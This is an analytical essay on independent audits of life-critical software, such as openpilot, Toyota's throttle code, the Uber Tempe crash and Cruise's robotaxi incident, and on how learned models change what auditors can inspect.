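# Outside audit of code in life-critical AI systems, and whether unreadable models weaken the case for it

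## What is there to audit in a life-critical system that contains a learned model?

A life-critical system, such as a pacemaker, a driving system or a flight control, is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Nearly all of them run on software, and often nobody outside the manufacturer has read it. In an outside audit, people who neither built the system nor answer to its maker examine it, either publicly or under confidentiality. *Killed by Code* (Sandler, Ohrstrom and colleagues, 2010), written for the Software Freedom Law Center, an American legal non-profit, made an early case for such audits. It called for the makers of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators to publish their source code, the human-readable instructions that people, and now AI tools, write.

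Since then, a growing share of what such systems do has come from learned models, whose behaviour a company sets by training them on data rather than writing out rules. But these models never work alone. Other software feeds them data, converts their output into action and sometimes overrules them, so working out what there is to audit requires looking at the whole system.

### The parts of a driver-assistance system

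openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, steers, accelerates and brakes on more than 300 models of car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. comma.ai publishes most of the code, which makes openpilot easy to dissect and, for the same reason, not very typical.

First, two cameras film the road, one with a wide and one with a narrow field of view, while a third films the driver. The device also takes readings from the car's own radar and internal network. Ordinary code then cleans up the data. For instance, owners mount the device at slightly different angles, so a routine warps each image to look as if a standard camera had taken it.

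The images then go to the learned model. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two neural networks. The first reduces the images to a compact set of numbers. The second takes the last two seconds of those numbers and computes a desired curvature (how sharply to turn) and a desired acceleration. Nobody at comma.ai wrote driving rules for either network. The model also outputs lane lines and road edges, but the system only displays them on the screen and doesn't use them to steer. The code therefore has no step that finds the lines and then steers between them.

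Everything else on the device is surrounding code, meaning the ordinary software around a learned model, including sensor handling, planning rules, limits, fallbacks, logging and updates. In openpilot, this code converts the desired curvature into commands that a particular make of car accepts. It can also do some of the driving. When Goff and colleagues tried their model with 500 users, the model only steered, and a conventional cruise-control rule set the speed from radar and the position of the car ahead. comma.ai's 2025 release notes for *openpilot 0.10* still describe such a rule in the standard "Chill" mode, while an "Experimental" mode lets the model set the speed.

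One piece of surrounding code runs on the panda, a small separate computer between the device and the car. This code is a runtime guard, a simpler component that checks a model's output while it runs and overrides it when it breaks a limit. The panda blocks any command outside its limits, whatever the model computed. comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* gives two requirements for the guard: the driver must be able to take back control at once by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. To meet the second, comma.ai limits steering so that the car takes at least 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

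The actuators, the hardware that turns the wheels and applies the brakes, come last. The car's own electronic controllers operate them and have the carmaker's limits built in.

The system also includes training data, training code and an update process, none of which is in the car. According to comma.ai's notes for *openpilot 0.11*, from early 2026, the company first trains a large simulator, a network of 2 billion parameters, on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. Given some road footage and a steering or acceleration command, the simulator generates the footage that would follow. The company then trains the much smaller driving network in this simulator. The video comes from customers' cars, since openpilot uploads driving data by default, as comma.ai explains on the project page *openpilot*. The company sends new models to those cars as software updates, so the model that an auditor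 examined in one release may be replaced in the next.

The division between written and learned parts also changes. In older versions, the network predicted where a human driver would be a moment later, and a hand-tuned planner worked out how to get there. comma.ai removed that planner from the car's steering software but kept using it to train the model until version 0.10. An auditor could once have read that part of the system as code, but it is now somewhere in the weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a learned model does.

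comma.ai maintains that this matters little for safety. In its post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* the company argues that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, because in a Level 2 system doing nothing is always a safe option. The argument rests on a driver who is paying attention, and openpilot checks attention with another learned model, which estimates from the driver-facing camera where the head is pointing and whether the eyes are open. So the panda's limits are free of neural networks, while part of the check on the driver is not.

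### Which parts a person can read

| Part of openpilot | Form | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| Image preparation, cruise-control rule, car-specific commands | Source code | The code |
| Safety code for the panda | Source code | The code and its tests |
| Driving model | Weights, plus code that runs them | Both |
| The car's own steering and brake controllers | The carmaker's software | Whatever volunteers can work out from the messages on the car's network |
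| Training data | Driving video | A small sample |
| Training code | Source code | Research papers that describe the method |

The gaps in the last two rows date back to at least 2022. In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) wanted to rebuild openpilot's model, but comma.ai had published only the network's structure and kept the training pipeline and nearly all of the data private, so they had to write their own pipeline. An independent code review by kvynlim, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, reports a similar gap as of March 2026. The public repository contains the trained weights but not the code that trains the simulator.

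Reading works well on something like the panda's safety code. Given a rule such as "if the distance to the car ahead is below X, brake", a reader can find X, ask where the number came from, check what happens at exactly X, and notice that the rule has no provision for a failed distance sensor. Testing is also easier because the panda's checks are comparisons with a threshold, so comma.ai tests only values close to each threshold. The documentation of *opendbc*, the comma.ai project that now holds this code, lists the other checks on the code: automatic analysis of the source, a car-industry rulebook for the C programming language called MISRA C, and tests that together must run every line. All of these methods rely on a line of code having a meaning that somebody can compare with what the line ought to do.

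Weights have no such meaning one by one. In a simple layer of a neural network, each output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's and b are weights, and f is some fixed, simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, through many layers. Training starts from more or less random weights and nudges all of them, again and again, in the direction that brings the final output closer to the desired one. Nothing in that procedure ties a particular weight to red lights or to braking distance. What w₁ contributes depends on x₁, and x₁ depends in turn on the weights in the layers before it. A programmer can read the code that runs the network and learn exactly how the numbers combine, but with different weights the same code would drive differently, or not drive at all.

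Size makes this worse but isn't the underlying cause. The image-processing part of the model that Chen and colleagues studied has 9.2 million weights, which is small. Someone reading one weight per second without stopping would finish in about three and a half months and learn nothing about how the car behaves at junctions. Chen and colleagues ask how an engineer could tell, if the model fails to stop at a red light, whether it detected the light. In an older design, with separate modules for perception and planning, the engineer could check the perception module's output. Chen and colleagues say they do not know how to tell with the learned model.

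A component is opaque when the person who needs to judge it cannot follow its workings. Interpretability researchers develop methods that try to explain what happens inside a learned model.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is its source code, since the data is how the model gets programmed. An auditor can learn something useful from that data, such as that it includes no night-time footage. But the data doesn't contain explicit rules either, and openpilot's 2.5 million minutes of footage would take nearly five years to watch.

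### How far an auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by what the auditor gets to work with.

- **Black-box access**: the auditor can only give inputs and see outputs, for example by playing road scenes to a driving model and recording the steering it computes.
- **White-box access**: the auditor can also examine and run the model's internals, including its weights, and can train the model further to see what changes.
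- **Outside-the-box access**: the auditor sees how the system was made and used, through code, data, documents and internal test results.

Access can also be grey-box, between black-box and white-box, when a company reveals some internal values and withholds others. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor can have it with or without the model's weights. Anyone who downloads openpilot has white-box access to its driving model but only part of the outside-the-box material. Source code is outside-the-box material, so Sandler and colleagues were asking the pacemaker makers for one part of outside-the-box access.

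### Who gets to look, and on what terms

People who argue about "opening up" a system may have any of four arrangements in mind.

Open source code is published under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share it. openpilot's main licence does this, and the same freedoms apply to the safety code. comma.ai can't forbid users to weaken the panda's limits, so it denies such versions the openpilot name and threatens to ban their users from its servers. For AI systems, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself where the developer cannot share it, and Schneier objects to that exemption.

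Open weights means that anyone can download a model's weights, but often not its training data or training code. A current example is Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model of roughly 30 billion parameters that NVIDIA released for commercial use in August 2026. NVIDIA also offers some datasets and training recipes, which open weights doesn't require. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Gary Marcus complains that open-weight releases benefit from open source's good reputation. He points out that people can read open-source code to see how it works, but they learn little about how an open-weight model works, even though they can run it and train it further.

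In a confidential inspection, a regulator's staff or an expert for a court reads the code and must keep it secret, and the public learns at most the verdict. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered this kind of inspection to makers of infusion pumps, the machines that deliver drugs and fluids to patients, after some 56,000 reports of adverse events in five years. Makers could submit their code for agency experts to analyse before the formal review. Sandler and colleagues welcomed the offer but thought it too weak, because makers could decline.

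Testing from outside requires the product but no code or permission. Besides rebuilding the model, Chen and colleagues tested openpilot on real roads, as anyone with the device and a suitable car could have done. They found that it drove well on highways but needed a human to prevent collisions on two-way streets without marked lanes.

### The dispute

Supporters of outside audit argue that makers miss faults and sometimes hide them. Guidant noticed in 2002 that its implanted defibrillators could short-circuit and changed its manufacturing, but it had not told doctors or the public by the time a 21-year-old patient died in 2005. Patients cannot protect themselves, since they cannot inspect the device and may not survive without it. Supporters also argue that many independent readers will find faults that the maker's own engineers overlook. The objection is that this reasoning suits systems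 made of written rules, but when dangerous behaviour comes from a model's weights, reading the published code will not reveal it. Casper and colleagues note that Google made a similar argument while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

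## What have outsiders found by reading safety-critical code, and what have they missed?

Makers of life-critical systems seldom let outsiders read their code, so there are few cases to study. The most informative is Toyota's engine software, because two outside teams read the same code within about three years and reached different conclusions. People wrote all of that software as rules, so neither team had to interpret a learned model.

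### NASA's four months with Toyota's code

From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry used sensors and software instead of a cable to link the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls engine power. The sensors read the pedal's position, and the software computed how far to open the throttle. Hundreds of Camry owners complained that their cars had sped up on their own. In August 2009, four people died when a Lexus, also made by Toyota, ran out of control near San Diego. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the pedal. But the public still suspected the electronics, and members of Congress questioned whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had the skills to investigate them. As the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* recounts,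 NHTSA then brought in NASA.

The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, released in 2011, describes the conditions under which NASA's team read Toyota's code. The team had from mid-April to mid-August 2010 and concentrated on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry, which had a consistently high rate of complaints. It worked in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take any code away. The comments in the code were in Japanese. But Toyota's engineers met the team several times a day, and the company flew in specialists to answer more than 100 formal requests. NASA engineer Michael Kirsch told WardsAuto that the investigators had unrestricted access to Toyota's data and designs, including 280,000 lines of code.

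The code was too long to read in full in four months, so the team relied on static analysis tools, which search code for known kinds of mistake without running it, such as using a variable before it has a value. The team ran several tools because each produced a largely different set of warnings. It also used model checking, in which a program explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the software. Finally, it built and tested working models of the throttle logic.

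None of this turned up a cause of unintended acceleration. The team found a lot of untidy code, including frequent breaches of Toyota's own coding rules, and one problem it could not resolve. A program keeps the working data of functions that haven't finished running in a block of memory called the stack. Toyota had set aside 4,096 bytes for it, and a software tool had calculated that the program would need at most 1,688 bytes, or 41% of that. But Toyota's code contained recursion, which safety rules normally forbid and which the tool could not handle. In recursion, a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and adds more data to the stack each time.

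Toyota answered that its engineers had checked the recursion by hand and that the spare memory gave a safe margin. It also said that an overflow would probably force the computer to restart, which had never happened in testing. NASA traced one recursive function, did not analyse the others, and listed further tests it had no time to run.

NASA did not find the electronics to be a likely cause of the events that drivers had reported, but it did not rule out a theoretical way for a software fault to open the throttle unnoticed. It also warned that no practical amount of testing could prove the software free of faults. U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood made a much stronger claim, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

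### Barr's eighteen months

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Camry failed to slow down. It left a 150-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and hit an embankment. Bookout was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed driver error. The lawyers who sued the company hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, the kind built into devices.

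Barr wrote in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the 2013 trial, that he and his team had the code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland and under confidentiality agreements. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle-safety research firm and a persistent critic of Toyota, puts the time at more than 20 months and describes guards who let no paper in or out. Barr could build on NASA's work, and he also had code that NASA never received, for a second chip designed to monitor the main processor. Toyota had no copy of that code, which belonged to its supplier Denso.

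Barr recalculated stack usage and found that the software could fill 94% of the stack before any recursion. That left a margin of roughly 250 bytes, where NASA had believed there were 2,400. According to Barr, Toyota's analysis had left out about 350 functions, some calls between functions, and the memory the operating system uses to switch between jobs.

*A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) places the operating system's data just past the end of the stack, where an overflow would overwrite it. That data included a record of which of the main processor's 24 tasks, or small programs, were alive, and a single changed bit in the record could stop a task for good. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also testified for the plaintiffs, though he had not seen the source code.

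The trial documents replace the name of the most important task with "Task X". Task X computed the throttle setting and also contained all five of the main processor's fail-safe modes, so anything that stopped the throttle calculation stopped those too. Another task would then keep driving the throttle motor with the last setting it had received, and the accelerator pedal would have no effect.

Two further safeguards should have caught this. One was a watchdog timer, hardware that restarts the computer unless the software signals it regularly. In the Camry, a routine run by a hardware timer sent that signal, and it kept doing so when most other tasks were dead. The other was the monitor chip, which compared the brake signal it received with the one the main processor reported. It could detect a dead Task X only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking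 would have to lift their foot completely off the pedal, which few people would do in a runaway car.

Barr's colleagues tested this by deliberately killing tasks in real cars. For 15 of the 24 tasks, at least one test ended without any safeguard reacting. In one test of Task X, the car accelerated past its set speed of 68 mph to more than 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Barr argued that the monitor chip could have restarted the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said this would have added no cost per car, because the chip already had the necessary signals and spare memory.

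He also reported more than 11,000 global variables, a count he took from NASA. Any part of a program can change a global variable, so a fault in one part can cause problems in an unrelated part. He found over 80,000 breaches of MISRA C, the rulebook that comma.ai also uses. NASA had checked 35 of the rules and counted 7,134 breaches.

In October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. The plaintiffs' own lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies that the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, so it was not a finding about software alone. In 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal investigation, but that case concerned what the company had concealed about floor mats and sticking pedals, not code.

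### Nobody showed the fault in a crash

Barr told the court that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, but he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. Restarting the car would have erased the evidence.

NHTSA did not accept the theory. Its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) responded to a Toyota Corolla owner who had cited Barr. Nobody had reproduced the failure in real driving. When testers killed Task X on purpose, the throttle froze but never opened suddenly, and pressing the brake afterwards cut the power. NHTSA argued that if the driver was already braking when the task died, the throttle would freeze at idle and the car would stop normally. That claim is hard to reconcile with a test in Barr's slides, in which a car with its brake lightly pressed when the task died continued at about 45 mph for more than 30 seconds. Barr also thought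 that one memory fault could both kill the task and change the throttle setting, but no test had produced that combination.

A year later, another denial, the Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), quoted a 2013 concession by lawyers in a separate class action against Toyota. The lawyers had conceded that their software experts could not identify a defect responsible for the many reported incidents, or reproduce one under driving conditions.

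Failure to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence than it sounds when the fault is rare. Koopman estimated that radiation and other random causes produce about 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per chip in every million hours of driving. Some 430,000 Camrys from one model year, each driven for an hour a day, cover about 157 million hours a year. That gives

157 × 0.2 ≈ 31 dangerous faults a year,

or one every 12 days or so. Safeguards would catch some of them. A test driver who covered a few thousand miles would almost certainly see none.

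NHTSA had a better argument, though, which relied on the fleet being so large. If Task X stopped running in some of those cars, drivers would report a pedal that did nothing, or a sudden loss of power on touching the brake, and the monitor chip would store a particular fault code. NHTSA did not find this pattern in complaints or warranty records. Most complaints described a car that surged in a car park while the brakes seemed to fail. A failure of Task X cannot explain that, because the brakes worked independently of the throttle.

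The National Academies had already reviewed the crash evidence. NHTSA had investigated 58 Camry crashes, mostly using event data recorders, which store the last seconds of pedal and speed readings. In 39 of them, investigators thought the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal. The recorders showed no braking in 29 of those and only late braking in six more. The reviewers judged that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation. They also repeated NASA's complaint, relevant to any audit of this kind, that Toyota's tasks shared one large memory space, which prevented some automated analysis and forced engineers to inspect the code by hand. But the review appeared in 2012, before Barr testified, so it can't be taken as a judgment of his stack calculation or the watchdog.

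Some of Barr's and Koopman's criticisms of the code's quality are also open to dispute. Koopman told the jury that the right academic number of global variables was zero. David Cummings, a software engineer whose company has worked for carmakers, objected to using global variables as a measure. In *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, Cummings (2017) counted at least 68 in 8,552 lines of code from Koopman's own research project, and calculated that a million lines written that way would have nearly 8,000. This is a fair criticism of the "zero" standard, but the comparison makes Toyota's code look better than it was because it assumes that Toyota had a million lines. On NASA's figures, the Camry had about 11,000 changeable global variables in some 296,000 lines, excluding comments, which is several times the density in Koopman's project.

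The evidence supports Barr's criticism of the design much better than his claims about what caused the crashes. NHTSA's reply concentrated on how a car would behave on the road if a software task died, and did not defend the watchdog or the original stack figure. Finding those weaknesses required long access, the monitor chip's code, and a refusal to rely on Toyota's answers. According to Barr, Toyota had wrongly told NASA that the 2005 Camry's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors. But reading the code could establish only that a failure was possible. Determining whether it had happened required crash records, and those mostly indicated that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

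Outsiders could not easily settle the argument, because the code stayed secret and the published reports were partly redacted. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how it and NASA reached their conclusions.

### Patients who wanted the code

*Killed by Code*'s lead author, Karen Sandler, has a heart condition that can cause sudden death, and her doctors recommended an implanted defibrillator. She asked manufacturers to show her the source code and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement, but none agreed. The FDA could not help either, since it did not normally examine source code when it approved a device. She had the defibrillator implanted anyway. Later, during a pregnancy, it misread harmless palpitations and gave her shocks she did not need. She had no way to change the software, so she took drugs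 to slow her heart until the pregnancy ended.

Besides the Guidant deaths, *Killed by Code* drew on two studies. In 2008, academic researchers showed that they could reprogram a defibrillator by radio from close range and make it deliver a shock. An analysis of medical-device recalls by Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggested that ordinary good testing would have caught nearly all the software failures involved. The report also noted that in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Bookout's lawyers got Toyota's code through a lawsuit, but because of that ruling, many patients with implants can't do the same.

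All this shows that closed medical software had faults and that patients had little recourse, but not that publishing the code would have led anyone to find the faults sooner. In 2010 hardly any life-critical device had public code for comparison.

In 2015, people with type 1 diabetes and other volunteers, including Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand, began publishing the code of OpenAPS, which reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, predicts blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill within hours, so the software is life-critical. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a version of the system with 97 children and adults. After 24 weeks, its users spent 71% of the time with their blood sugar in the target range, against 55% for people with a sensor and an ordinary pump. Neither group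 had severe low blood sugar. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, which a non-profit had developed from another patient-built system.

In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised combinations of diabetes devices after a patient's home-built set-up had given repeated overdoses of insulin. Many early users also depended on old Medtronic pumps with a security flaw that let outside software control them, and Medtronic recalled those pumps the same year. The trial compared an automated system with a manual one, so it did not test whether open code is safer than closed code that does the same job. It does show that publishing life-critical code is compatible with good clinical results and regulatory approval.

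### Do many readers find more?

The programmer Eric Raymond famously claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted a large share of the world's web traffic. A browser could send a server a short message, state that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the stated length, so it returned the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty lines were public from early 2012, but Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon did not report them until April 2014. Although millions of people used OpenSSL, very few had any reason to read its code, and the project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

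The xz backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a small compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. Jia Tan then hid malicious code in what looked like damaged test files. The instruction that activated it was only in the packages prepared for distribution, not in the public repository where reviewers normally look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, then read the code and found the backdoor. With closed software he could have noticed the same delay, but would have had much more trouble finding the cause.

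Statistical comparisons don't strongly favor either open or closed code. Coverity, which sells one of the analysis tools that NASA used, reported for 2013 that open-source projects had 0.59 defects per thousand lines and commercial ones 0.72. Those projects had chosen to use its scanner, so they were probably more careful than most. Guido Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 open and closed packages and found no significant difference in their severity. Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, found that in one version of the Linux kernel, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely as other files to contain a vulnerability. Complicated files attract more developers, so the number of developers may not be the cause, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that code gets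 safer simply because more people look at it. Finding defects seems to depend on whether somebody competent has the time and a reason to look, as Barr did.

### When software does the reading

AI tools have made reading code for flaws much cheaper. In *Partnering with Mozilla to Improve Firefox's Security* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had examined nearly 6,000 files of code from the Firefox browser, which is among the most heavily tested open-source programs. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. A month later, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* reported that a stronger model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that human readers had overlooked for 27 years. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total,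 and produced several dozen other findings.

Attackers can also pay for AI to do this work. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 to turn the Firefox flaws into working attacks. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and two succeeded, both in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. On a similar test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Keeping code closed now protects it less than it did, because Mythos Preview could also find flaws in programs when it had only the compiled version, which machines run but people can barely read.

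Fixing flaws has not become easier as quickly as finding them has. When Anthropic published the Mythos results, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Bad reports also take up maintainers' time. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, ended its payments for reported flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. Delays are particularly serious for a pacemaker or a car, where a fix may need new safety tests and a visit to a clinic or a garage.

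Most of these results concern memory errors, which a tool can confirm by making the program crash. Toyota's watchdog ran as its programmers had written it, without crashing, so only someone who knew that a watchdog should detect a dead task could recognize the fault.

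## How much dangerous behaviour lies in code that can be read?

Unlike Toyota's throttle software, driverless-car software combines code written by programmers with parts learned from data. For a few crashes, investigators have published enough to show what each part did. The most detailed account is of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Tempe, second by second

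On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing one. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also reconstructs what the software computed.

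The car's software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her, and the software changed the label to "other", meaning an unknown object. It changed the label back to vehicle at 4.2 seconds, then alternated between the two before switching to bicycle at 2.6 seconds. It switched to "other" at 1.5 seconds and back to bicycle at 1.2 seconds.

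Labelling objects from sensor data is normally a job for a learned model, and nobody could have predicted this sequence of labels by reading code. But people had written the rules for what to do with the labels. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal", the usual destination for an object of that type. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history of positions, the software predicted that this "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along the next lane, as traffic there usually does.

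The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved farther and the plan no longer worked.

Uber's design also gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The NTSB blamed the missing goal for both the wrong labels and the wrong predicted paths, so even the labelling failure may have been partly due to the design.

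The last set of rules concerned braking. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it gave the operator no warning. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The car would then brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

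A reader could have found the flaw in these rules by simple arithmetic. The rules defined an emergency as a hazard that the permitted braking could not avoid. A second later, the car would be nearly 20 metres closer. Unless the obstacle moved away or a path around it opened up, the permitted braking still could not avoid it, so the car would hardly ever brake fully for a real emergency.

### What the braking rules cost

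When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With full permitted braking from that moment, its speed at impact would have been

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or roughly 18 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the car would have struck her with about a fifth of the energy.

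This calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up, which was long because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase. At the limit of 5 m/s³, reaching full braking takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had before impact. If the software had started braking at once but obeyed that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same arithmetic gives about 24 mph. Removing the one-second pause would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also raised the limit.

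The prediction rules probably did more harm. The car was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and even within its original limits it could have stopped in about 42 metres. It did not brake because the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

| What went wrong | Learned or written | Could a reader of the code or design have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels kept changing and were never "pedestrian" | Learned perception, most likely | No, but tests and driving logs could show it |
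| Software discarded past positions at each new label | Written | Yes, though the danger is clear only to someone who knows how often labels change |
| Unknown objects counted as stationary | Written | Yes |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal | Written | Yes |
| One second without braking | Written | Yes |
| Braking could build up only slowly | Written | Yes |
| No full braking merely to soften a crash | Written | Yes |
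| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Design decision | Yes, in the design documents |

The last row concerns a system that Volvo builds into the car. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

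Uber's written rules determined what the car did when its perception failed, and no perception system is flawless. With flawless perception, the rules would have done no harm that night. Uber rewrote them after the crash. The software now keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and brakes hard even if it can only soften the impact. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules, because the revised software also labelled her correctly from 88 metres away.

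### The robotaxi that pulled over

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Philip Koopman, the engineer who had testified against Toyota, reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from reports that Cruise had commissioned. He warns that those reports are partly redacted and probably show the company in the best possible light.

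Before the impact, while the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up by 8 mph because a learned model had predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, in front of the other car. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and that car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. Someone reading the design could have noticed that gap, and could also have looked for a rule that slows the taxi for anyone in a crosswalk, as California law requires of drivers.

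The software then lost track of the woman about two seconds before the taxi hit her. This was a perception failure that reading the code would not have revealed. Koopman notes that braking when she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented any contact.

What happened next depended more on a design decision. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that after a collision its software chose between pulling over and staying put, based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In this case, the software wrongly registered a side impact and commanded the taxi to pull over. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff had connected to it. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The taxi stopped only because its software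 detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The wrong collision type came from perception, since the woman was largely hidden from the lidar at close range. But someone at Cruise had decided that a car which had just hit something could move again without asking a human. A reader of the code could have questioned that decision by asking what would happen if the collision type was wrong. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so testing would probably not have raised the question. Looking for bugs would not have helped either, since the consultants who investigated for Cruise found no hardware or software failure.

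Outsiders also learned of the dragging late. The lawyers' report released by Cruise (2024) found that more than 100 employees had been told about it before the company met with officials the next day. In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise played or tried to play the video but did not point out the dragging.

Another Cruise crash, in March 2023, fits the sceptics' case better. A taxi drove into the back of an articulated bus even though its lidar had detected the bus correctly. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, reports that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the lidar data. The article lists the crash as an example of both human error in coding and a model that needed updating. An auditor would examine the code under the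 first description and the model under the second, and Cruise's public account does not establish which is right.

### What developers of open driving software fix

Openpilot and two large open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, have public records of every repair. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study in which Tang and colleagues sorted 235 openpilot bugs. About 31% concerned the interface with particular cars and 26% planning and control, nearly all of which is ordinary code. The other 100 bugs concerned the learned model, the hardware or the user interface. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and He, 2025) examined 1,331 fixes in Apollo and Autoware, and found that those involving path planning, data flow and configuration were among the most common.

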